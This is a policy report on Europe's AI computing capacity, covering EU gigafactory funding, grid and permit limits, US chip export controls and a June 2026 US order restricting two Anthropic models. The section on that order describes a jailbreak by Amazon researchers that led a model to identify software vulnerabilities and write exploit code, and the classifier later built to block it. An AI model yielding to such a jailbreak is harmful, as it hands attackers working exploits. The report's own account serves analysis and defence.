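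A region can greatly increase its computing capacity and still have a smaller share of the world's total. In April 2025, OpenAI proposed that the EU increase its inference capacity by 300 per cent by 2030, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI lays out its grand AI blueprint for Europe* (2025). This would quadruple the EU's inference capacity, but at current rates world capacity grows almost fivefold in two years. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal, because it would be an obvious customer for the new data centres.

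HeadTopics' *EU-Blaupause*, a summary of an article by the German technology site heise, gives the blueprint's aim as 36 GW by 2030. If this is 15 per cent of the total, the world would have 240 GW. The figure in gigawatts is more useful than the percentage because planners can convert it into sites, power lines and money, and because it doesn't depend on what American companies do. If an investment bubble burst and those companies stopped building, Europe's share would rise although Europe had gained no chips.

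The 15 per cent target looks political rather than calculated. Europe 2031 uses the same figure for 2031 in its hopeful alternative future, as a step towards matching Europe's share of the world economy, about 25 per cent. Basing the target on that share makes sense if demand for AI follows the size of an economy, but a country that adopts AI slowly would need less. Before committing money, governments should compare the target with an estimate of what their hospitals, armed forces and companies would use.

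### Gigafactories and national projects

The gigafactories would be much larger than the EU's 19 AI factories. The original plan of April 2025 provided €20bn for up to five gigafactories, each with over 100,000 chips, according to Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*. Dividing €20bn by 500,000 chips gives €40,000 a chip, which would also have to cover the building, cooling and network.

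The formal call for bids came out on 30 July 2026 and supports up to seven sites. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), up to four projects can each receive €500m from the EU, and up to three larger ones can each receive €1bn. Member states will match the €5bn total, and the Commission expects the resulting €10bn to attract another €20bn from private investors.

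The call requires the smaller projects to eventually have at least three times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory, and the larger ones at least four times as many. The Decoder's *EU plans five AI gigafactories with 100,000 high-performance AI chips* describes 100,000 chips as roughly four times the size of existing facilities, which implies that the largest now has about 25,000. On that basis, seven gigafactories would have at least 600,000 chips. Spending €30bn on 600,000 chips works out at €50,000 a chip, a quarter more than the original plan implied.

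The sum of €30bn is small by American standards. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725bn for the year, though not all of it is for AI. At that rate, the four companies together spend €30bn in less than three weeks.

The gigafactories would also provide only a small part of the capacity that the 15 per cent target requires. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 600,000 chips need 1.2 GW, about 3 per cent of the 36 GW required. At €40,000 a chip, each gigawatt costs €20bn, so increasing Europe's capacity from 2 to 36 GW would cost about €680bn. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that private companies would have to build nearly all of the capacity.

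Under the AI Gigafactories call, the EU and the participating states act as "anchor customers". They buy computing time from the sites instead of paying for the buildings, which gives investors some guaranteed income. According to the EU supercomputing body's announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), most of the public money will come from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. Expanding the sites therefore depends on later budget decisions.

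The timetable has slipped several times. The Commission first promised the call for the last quarter of 2025 and then for early 2026, but it opened only in July, with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets the deadline at 3 December 2026 for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, which have longer because some governments need more time to approve the money. The sites are to start operating within 18 months of signing their contracts, so a consortium that signed in the middle of 2027 would open by the end of 2028.

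When the call opened, 18 member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time together. CursDeGuvernare's *Giga-fabricile de AI pe care le pregătește UE se lovesc de capacitatea* reported in 2025 that Romania had not signed, although it had proposed a gigafactory with 100,000 AI chips at Cernavodă and Doicești. The Netherlands and Belgium had not signed either.

France has the largest plans outside the EU programme. The Nordic countries host most of Europe's AI computing today, but Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have 37 per cent of it by 2031, followed by Norway and Germany with 9 per cent each. The largest planned sites include gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal. France's steady supply of nuclear power suits AI training.

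Germany's best-known project is smaller but started sooner. Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA agreed a partnership worth around €1bn to add AI chips to an existing data centre in Munich by early 2026, according to SAP's *Industrial AI Made in Europe* (2025). SAP provides the software, and planned customers include public bodies and defence companies. The partners want to keep control of the data in Europe while using American chips. This might be enough for hospital records if the contracts are good, but an intelligence service would also have to consider whether it could maintain the system without NVIDIA's help.

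### Electricity, grid connections and permits

Industrial electricity in the EU costs more than twice as much as in the United States, as the AI Office's experts pointed out, but the price of power matters less than the price of chips. A chip that costs €40,000 and lasts five years costs about €0.91 an hour. If it draws 2 kilowatts and electricity costs €0.15 a kilowatt-hour, power adds €0.30 an hour. Halving the price of electricity would reduce the total cost by about 12 per cent. The extra cost is a disadvantage for a company that sells computing time on thin margins, but a government could reasonably accept it for a military or medical system.

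An industry report covered by DataCentreNews UK found that access to electricity, connection times and permits had replaced finance as the main constraint on new data centres in Europe. The grids around Dublin, Amsterdam and Frankfurt are already at capacity, and companies cannot solve that by paying more per kilowatt-hour.

The blueprint's target also goes far beyond the Commission's energy planning. *Stromfresser sollen uns souverän machen* quotes a senior EU official who expects the power demand of all European data centres to grow from 12 GW to 60 GW by 2035. Present plans would provide only 42 GW by then, according to taz. If only AI capacity grew, from 2 to 36 GW, total demand would reach about 46 GW in 2030, already more than the supply planned for 2035. A serious case for the target has to show where this electricity would come from.

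Running 36 GW continuously for a year takes about 315 terawatt-hours (TWh). *Why half-measures won’t solve Europe’s data-centre energy crisis*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts the shortfall in electricity supply at 80 TWh by 2030. That figure already includes new demand from industry, data centres, heat pumps and electric cars. The think tank proposes giving heavy industry faster access to the grid, so that wealthier data centre owners don't delay the move away from fossil fuels. Planners therefore have to decide who connects first, because a steelworks and a data centre may need the same substation.

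The Cloud and AI Development Act would mainly speed up permits. Each member state would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where authorities would have no more than twelve months to decide on a data centre's permit. Zones at closed coal plants could reuse the plants' grid connections, as the AI Office's experts suggested. Without an existing grid connection, a quick permit would achieve little, since the owner would still have to wait for a power line.

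Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act in late November 2026. If they agreed in 2027 and governments then took a year to designate zones, builders could get their first permits under the new rules in 2029, leaving a year to meet the 2030 target. Member states could save time by choosing sites and reserving grid capacity now, under their own laws.

Faster permits also have opponents. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, argues that the Commission is weakening environmental rules for data centres and will drive up everyone's electricity bills. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch wants operators to publish their energy and water use, and wants authorities to approve new sites only if they bring additional renewable power. Publishing these figures would cost little and help planners, who need the same information. Requiring new renewable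 power would slow some projects but reduce the risk that local opposition stops them altogether.

### The case in "Europe 2031"

The best-known argument for a large expansion is "Europe 2031", a fictional scenario in which Europe depends on American AI and loses its influence when the United States restricts access from 2029. It came out three days before the real American order to Anthropic in June 2026 (AI World, *Where is European AI compute heading*, 2026). Daan Juijn, who explained the scenario's proposals to the press, was also a lead author of the RAND Europe study, so neither publication counts as independent support for the other.

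The Europe 2031 scenario proposes that Europe let American cloud companies build data centres on its territory in return for guarantees of access, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The proposal rests on the belief that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's computing capacity. Juijn would prefer the data centres to be European-owned and to run on sustainable power, but does not make this a condition.

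In *Europe 2031: A Response*, Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher at the University of Strathclyde, argues that this conclusion rests on several unstated assumptions: that data centres would protect Europe from American pressure even though the leading developers would still be American, that Europe can't help to slow the race, and that building more capacity either won't speed up AI development or won't do harm by doing so. Weiler offers an alternative story in which cheaper models soon copy the best ones, so losing access to the best ones does much less damage. In the comments, a reader defends the scenario as a warning, comparing it to a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report. That is a fair defence of the story, but it doesn't justify basing a budget on it.

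Another commenter on the essay, pmanen, makes the more damaging objection that the scenario warns against dependence on the United States but recommends data centres with American chips, models and operators. If European law could keep the data centres running after a US cut-off, Europe could use the chips for open-weight models, which would be a valuable reserve. An American owner would also have billions of euros of equipment at stake and a strong reason to lobby against restrictions. But the order would come from the US government, which might accept that loss. A data centre also cannot run a closed model whose developer has withdrawn it. Before granting a permit, a host government should therefore negotiate a right to take over the machines in an emergency.

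On Weiler's question about the speed of AI development, Europe 2031 argues that data centres in Europe would not increase the world's total computing power, because chip factories already run at close to full capacity and the chips would otherwise go elsewhere. This holds as long as chips are the scarcest input. If American companies had more chips than they could power, European sites with spare electricity would add to the total and could speed up development.

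In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner points out that Europe could mistakenly dismiss a real danger or commit to preparing for one that never materialises. She criticises the scenario for dramatising the first mistake and ignoring the second. The second could cost €680bn. Even if private investors paid most of that, the public would still pay for new power lines and might have to rescue failed projects.

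### Idle and outdated chips

Public computing sites may also fail for lack of users. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU plans for AI (giga)factories*, ask whether the sites will become sanctuaries of innovation or "cathedrals in the desert". They examine the locations, the type of computer and the kind of AI that Europe is likely to run, all of which affect demand. For example, a cluster designed for training is a poor purchase if most local companies only want to use finished models.

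Virkkunen has argued that demand already exists, because Europe has about 7,000 AI start-ups and their main obstacle is a lack of computing capacity. The Brussels Times reported 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories, but these came from groups that want to build the sites, not from customers who have promised to use them, so they don't prove that the demand exists. Start-ups may be short of computing time because they are short of money, in which case they will not rent a gigafactory's chips at full price.

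Investors should be cautious about some estimates of demand. SAP expects Europe's AI market to exceed €20bn by 2030 and to require more than 22 GW of data centre capacity. At €20bn a gigawatt, 22 GW of AI capacity would cost €440bn, or €88bn a year if the chips lasted five years, which is more than a €20bn market could cover. Either the two figures measure different things or one of them is badly wrong, and a bidder who relies on both should explain which is the case.

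Leaving chips idle adds much more to costs than expensive electricity does. The €0.91 an hour for a €40,000 chip assumes that it is always in use. If it is used half the time, the cost of each hour of use doubles to €1.83, and that increase is six times the saving from halving the price of electricity. Idle chips also lose value, because customers will pay less for them once faster ones are available.

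The design of the 2026 call reduces these risks for taxpayers. Governments commit to buying computing time, so private investors bear most of the loss if other customers stay away. Consortia can also buy their chips in two phases and choose newer ones for the second. Governments may still pay for hours that nobody uses, but they could limit this waste by listing in advance the universities, hospitals or public agencies that can take over unused time at short notice. The list would also be useful in an emergency, when a ministry might need those chips itself.

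Some idle capacity is deliberate, because a reserve kept in case a foreign supplier withdraws will be partly unused most of the time. A plan should state the size and yearly cost of this reserve separately. Otherwise, operators can describe any empty data hall as a strategic reserve, and auditors may recommend selling the actual reserve.

### Early signs of failure

A government can tell before 2030 whether the expansion is working. The thresholds in this table are judgements, but officials can use tenders, contracts and operating data to check whether each one has been met.

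| When | What to check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2026 | Bids for the larger gigafactories | Fewer than three bids with private money behind them |
| 4 February 2027 | Bids for the smaller gigafactories | Another extension, or governments without an approved budget |
| During 2027 | Gigafactory contracts | Winners with no grid connection date or no paying customers |
| End of 2027 | Cloud and AI Development Act | No final text, and no national sites ready |
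| End of 2028 | First gigafactories and Europe's share | No site running, or a share below about 9 per cent |
| Six months after each opening | Hours that customers use | Chips busy less than half the time, apart from the declared reserve |

The 9 per cent comes from the earlier formula. If Europe's share starts at 5 per cent at the end of 2026 and grows by the same factor each year, it must be 6.6 per cent in 2027, 8.7 in 2028 and 11.4 in 2029 to reach 15 per cent in 2030. A result close to the threshold could still be misleading, because Europe 2031 projects that, with no change in policy, the share will rise to 8 per cent in 2028 as sites already under way open, then fall back towards 5 per cent. Officials should therefore also check how much capacity has secured grid connections and financing for 2029 and 2030.

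## Securing AI chips under export controls

A consortium that wins a gigafactory contract in 2027 will have to buy its chips under American export rules, even if the chips never pass through the United States. In late 2026 these rules place few restrictions on most European orders, but they can change quickly. In January 2025 the US government published a cap on chip sales that would have applied to more than half of the EU's member states.

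### How a chip control works

US export controls distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main category of controlled chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, according to a calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of weaker chips, the category also includes chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough.

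Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will own or use it. The United States sorts countries into groups, with the strictest rules for Group D:5. This group contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules also depend on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so the Hamburg subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese.

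Officials decide on licence applications under a published policy. With a "presumption of approval", they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. With a "presumption of denial", the exporter has to persuade them to make an exception. Officials can also cap the number of chips or set conditions on their use, such as barring the buyer from renting them to certain customers.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends this system to chips made abroad. An NVIDIA chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Spain never enters the United States, but it falls under US law because American technology went into designing and making it. The order doesn't automatically need a licence, but the US government can require one later by changing its list of countries or uses, without asking Taiwan or Spain to change their laws. Foreign manufacturers comply because they could otherwise lose the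 American tools and software they depend on.

### The diffusion framework

The most ambitious chip control so far was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Until then, BIS had mainly tried to keep AI chips away from China and other countries of concern. Now it set out to control where in the world anyone could build a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Exporting advanced chips to any destination would require a licence, with exceptions for buyers BIS considered low-risk.

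Companies based in 18 favoured countries could avoid the licence by signing a certificate in which they promised, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere. Limits applied to all other countries except Macau and those in group D:5. The table gives these limits in H100s, at 16,000 TPP each.

| Route for buyers outside the favoured countries | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
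| Small orders, no licence | 26.9m TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790m TPP per country for 2025–2027 | About 49,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after security assurances from the government | Up to 1,580m TPP per country | About 99,000 |
| Operator that BIS has approved for one country | 633m TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5,064m in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 317,000 |

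Romania, for example, was not a favoured country, and its proposed gigafactory would have needed about twice the national cap if it used 100,000 H100s. The cap counted performance, so fewer chips would have fit under it if they were faster. The operator could have applied for approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which involved an intensive security review. Romania could also have let an American cloud company build the site. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips for approved companies from favoured countries did not count towards the host country's cap. The framework thus gave capped countries a reason to prefer American operators, which is a problem for governments that want control over their own AI.

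Negele and colleagues report that the framework restricted chip exports to 18 EU member states, but according to the rule's own list, the number is 17. The list includes ten of the 27 EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), which contains the list as it entered the regulations, has the same ten. The list has 18 entries besides the United States, which may explain the error.

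BIS said that in choosing the favoured countries it had looked for governments with safeguards against diversion (the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden users) and for economies whose firms would use AI to advance shared security interests. Alliance membership did not decide the list, which included Ireland, a country outside NATO, but left out NATO members Poland and Portugal.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). One of its reasons was that the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The formal repeal took another 18 months. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial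 Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that parts of the text were still in the online code of US regulations in August 2026.

The cap never restricted a European buyer. But *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes the framework as a clear signal that the United States is willing and able to control other countries' access to AI computing power. Planners have good reason to read it the same way, because a later administration could write a similar rule.

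### The rules since November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by remotely using chips in other countries' data centres. For example, a Chinese developer that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips had been able to rent them in Malaysia.

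The new rule drops the worldwide licence requirement, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it keeps the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Before November, exports of advanced chips needed a licence if they were going to about 40 countries, or to companies from China and other D:5 countries wherever those companies were located, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists new licence requirements for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.

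None of these six countries is in Europe. But the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). An EU member state could therefore lose licence-free access without a vote in Congress.

The bigger change for most European sites is that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. That is about 750 H100s, less than 1 per cent of a gigafactory. A site that rented 1,000 H100s to the European research arm of a Chinese carmaker would exceed the threshold. Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for the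 systems that recommend products or posts.

The control also applies to chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs American permission if it later begins to serve such customers above the threshold. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

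It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A court might strike down this part of the rule, or Congress might pass the bill and settle the question. European operators would be unwise to wait for either before checking their customers, because the checks cost far less than a missed delivery of chips.

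The announcement also describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as evidence of a split within the US government. European officials who want a change to the rule should therefore not negotiate with the Commerce Department alone.

### One order of 100,000 chips

Suppose the operator of a European gigafactory orders 100,000 NVIDIA chips. The order passes through at least four jurisdictions before anyone can use it.

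| Step | Where | Who could stop it | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | United States | US government | Larger customers ahead in the queue |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | US and Taiwanese governments | Full factories, too few lithography machines |
| Memory | Mostly South Korea | US and South Korean governments | Too little high-bandwidth memory |
| Packaging and server assembly | Mostly Asia | US government and the host country | One missing component |
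| Delivery | To the European site | US government, until the chips arrive | An unfinished building or grid connection |
| Operation | European site | US government, for spare parts, software and new uses | Failed chips and no spares |

The United States appears in every row because its rules cover the finished chip, the technology behind it and its later use. Its simplest option would be to block the sale, since NVIDIA is an American company and would have to comply. Taiwan and South Korea could also delay or stop an order under their own laws, but they have less reason to, because their economies depend on these exports. A war or blockade in Taiwan, where the chips are fabricated, would also stop the order, whatever licences the buyer held.

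The location of the assembly plant has mattered more since November, because chips sent to a contractor in Malaysia or Thailand to be built into servers now need an export licence. BIS kept an exception for manufacturing that may cover these shipments, but the buyer should have the supplier name the factories in the contract and confirm that the exception applies to them.

An order can also arrive late without any government interfering. At €40,000 a chip, the order is worth about €4bn, less than 1 per cent of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to invest in 2026. When chips are scarce, NVIDIA has commercial reasons to serve those four first. A shortage of one component, such as memory, can delay the whole order, because the processors are useless without it. The buyer might not know whether a delay is due to a shortage or to quiet political pressure. Fixed delivery dates,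 with compensation if the supplier misses them, would make the cause easier to identify.

### ASML and the Dutch controls

ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines gives Europe its own chokepoint. The Dutch government blocked sales of these machines to China under American pressure, then tightened controls on some deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns. ASML also leads the market for these older machines, but Chinese firms have begun to make simpler versions.

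Negele and colleagues conclude that the Dutch restrictions significantly slowed China's progress in advanced chipmaking. They cite reports that Huawei produced only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, compared with the roughly one million American chips that Chinese firms imported in 2024. It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to the Dutch restrictions, because the United States has also restricted other chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory.

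National governments are mainly responsible for granting or refusing export licences. The EU has common rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but little power to supervise how member states apply them. Negele and colleagues cite the Pegasus spyware controversy, in which banned tools still received export licences. The Commission could therefore propose a policy on ASML as part of a European chip strategy, but the Dutch government would have to carry it out.

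### Could ASML secure Europe's chips?

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on ASML's machines, with Huawei's Ascend 910C as a partial exception. Chipmakers need new machines to expand and ASML's engineers to maintain existing ones. If Washington cut off Europe's chips, the Dutch government could in theory delay deliveries to TSMC or withhold maintenance until chip shipments resumed. NVIDIA would then have fewer chips to sell to American customers. Negele and colleagues mention this as an extreme scenario and stress that they do not recommend it.

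Europe's threat to withhold lithography machines is weaker than it looks, partly because it would also hurt Europe. TSMC makes the chips that Europe wants, so any fall in its output would make European buyers wait longer. The threat would also take effect more slowly than a US order, which could stop the next shipment of chips within days, because a chipmaker denied a new machine can keep its existing ones running. Withholding maintenance would work faster, but it would harm Taiwan, which had done nothing to Europe.

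ASML also depends on the United States, the country it would be pressuring. Its Cymer division, which makes lasers for the machines, is there, as is much of ASML's workforce. An American ban on exporting Cymer's parts could stop ASML from finishing new machines. Denying service to TSMC might itself breach the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Europe also relies on the United States for military protection, cloud services and part of its energy supply, and few governments would risk all of these over a chip order.

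Europe could instead offer Washington tighter restrictions on China in return for chips. But China might retaliate against European companies, and the Netherlands would probably suffer most. Tighter restrictions would also give Chinese firms more reason to replace ASML. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, already uses repeated exposures on older machines to make 7-nanometre chips, and possibly 5-nanometre ones. Another company, SiCarrier, is reportedly developing an extreme-ultraviolet machine. Some experts doubt that further restrictions would speed up these efforts much, since China already treats self-sufficiency in chips as a top priority. They may be right, but ASML would still lose sales in China.

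ASML therefore gives Europe some bargaining power but not a usable threat. The United States pressed for Dutch cooperation, and it has previously exempted allies from the Foreign Direct Product Rule when they adopted equivalent controls. Europe could propose a similar exchange, in which the Netherlands would keep its restrictions in line with American ones and the United States would guarantee chips to all 27 member states. The guarantee should name all of them because the diffusion framework favoured the Netherlands but left out most of the EU. Other member states would also have to give the Dutch a reason to bargain on their behalf, perhaps by agreeing to share the losses if China retaliated.

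### What a plan can do

The UAE has already obtained written supply terms. In May 2025 it announced a deal under which the United States would let it import 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year, enough for five gigafactories. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, a copy of the US regulation, lists who may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, including government agencies, the Emirati technology group G42 and eight American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. But G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise, which is a short time in which to plan a data centre.

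A European agreement should last at least as long as it takes to build and equip a site, and it should protect orders that buyers have already signed. When BIS changed the rules in November, it protected only shipments that were already in transit and arrived within 30 days. A gigafactory buying its chips in two phases could lose the whole second phase under a similar change. A new president might abandon even a good agreement, as the diffusion framework lasted only four months before the next administration abandoned it. European governments and companies can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

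The EU should not assume that Washington regards it as a priority. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends a more generous American approach to chip exports, but its six priority partners are the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom. It also wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies. CNAS hoped to draw Brazil closer through a special partnership, but chip exports to Brazil now require licences.

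Spare chips are the only protection that works without American consent once the buyer has them. At an invented failure rate of 5 per cent a year, a site with 100,000 chips would need almost 10,000 spares to keep its full capacity through a two-year cut-off. At €40,000 each, they would cost about €390m and lose value every year. The invented country in the previous section needed 5,700 chips for its most sensitive work, which would require about 560 spares at a cost of €22m. A government can therefore afford to protect its critical services with spares, and could let commercial sites lose capacity slowly as their chips fail. The spares can do less urgent work until someone needs them. They would not replace the supplier's software updates, so the plan should also check how long the site could run safely without those updates.

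A second supplier helps with shortages more than with export controls. AMD, NVIDIA's best-known competitor, is also American. Huawei is not a safe alternative, because BIS guidance from May 2025 in effect bars even non-Americans from using or servicing Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. A European chip made by TSMC would still fall under US law. Under the November rule, the chip designer's home country also affects whether a factory needs a licence to hand over the finished chips. Holland & Knight warn that designers from some countries, including Israel, face immediate disruption. A European government that funds a chip start-up should find out how the rule treats its country before the company places its first order.

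Good security makes it easier for an exporter to approve a chip sale. The diffusion framework required approved data centres to meet FedRAMP High, a strict American standard for government cloud services, and to vet their owners, staff and suppliers. Those requirements no longer apply, but they indicate what American officials regard as a trustworthy site. The EU could write similar requirements into the gigafactory contracts, along with the checks on customers' ownership that exporters now need.

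Customer checks are difficult for military and intelligence sites, because a defence ministry will not want to tell an American supplier who uses its computers. The ministry could avoid most of this problem by keeping such sites separate and certifying that only European public bodies have access. Commercial sites cannot do this, and their operators will need legal advice on which customer records European data protection law lets them share with an American exporter.

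## Securing access to foreign AI models

Chips and data centres are of little use to a European ministry if the developer of its AI model withdraws the service. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The interruption lasted less than three weeks. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) cites legal commentators who say this was the first time export controls had restricted a live AI service.

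### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company put Fable on general sale on 9 June with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use AI to defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*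 (2026).

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so American customers also lost access to the affected models, though older models kept working.

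Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. The eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could all produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

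### An uncertain legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

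Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns users linked to a list of countries such as China and Russia, whereas the order covered every foreign national, including Danes. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights or the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

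The government could reply that access may gradually transfer the technology itself, because a foreign developer can question a model millions of times and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this unconvincing. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from them with enough effort.

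An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even a good legal case would have done little for a European hospital, because Anthropic had to obey the order within hours and a court would have taken much longer to decide whether it was lawful.

### Europe's reaction and the end of the controls

The European Commission said on 14 June that it was assessing the practical effects and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. The next day Virkkunen described Europe as an economic opportunity rather than a security risk, Newman (2026) reported in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance",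 according to The Next Web (2026). French leaders called for faster support for Mistral.

European leaders also met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the defence think tank RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the order there. The important negotiations were between Anthropic and the US government.

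Those talks restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing models.

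In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the government's right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and did not promise notice or an appeal. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the original order and had not needed to. He added that BIS could also restrict other developers' models if those developers did not cooperate with the government before release, according to S&P Global (2026).

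### What one short case can show

The episode shows that being an ally does not protect a country's access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the British government got no exemption. Stated policy did not protect access either. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing for AI models, but Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days later.

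The case is much weaker evidence of how long a cut-off could last. American customers had lost Fable too, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could spare Americans, and the government could more easily maintain it for months. Developers may well build such checks to avoid another worldwide shutdown. European officials should ask suppliers whether they are doing so, since a check that protects American customers would also make it easier to exclude European ones.

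The case also does not show that the United States would cut off Europe to win a trade dispute. The stated reason was security, and a specific technical fix helped to end it. In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call*, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, argues that a "kill switch" is now real, but that a large or long suspension of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely. It also cites a more political example from October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela because of an American executive order.

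### Limits that developers set themselves

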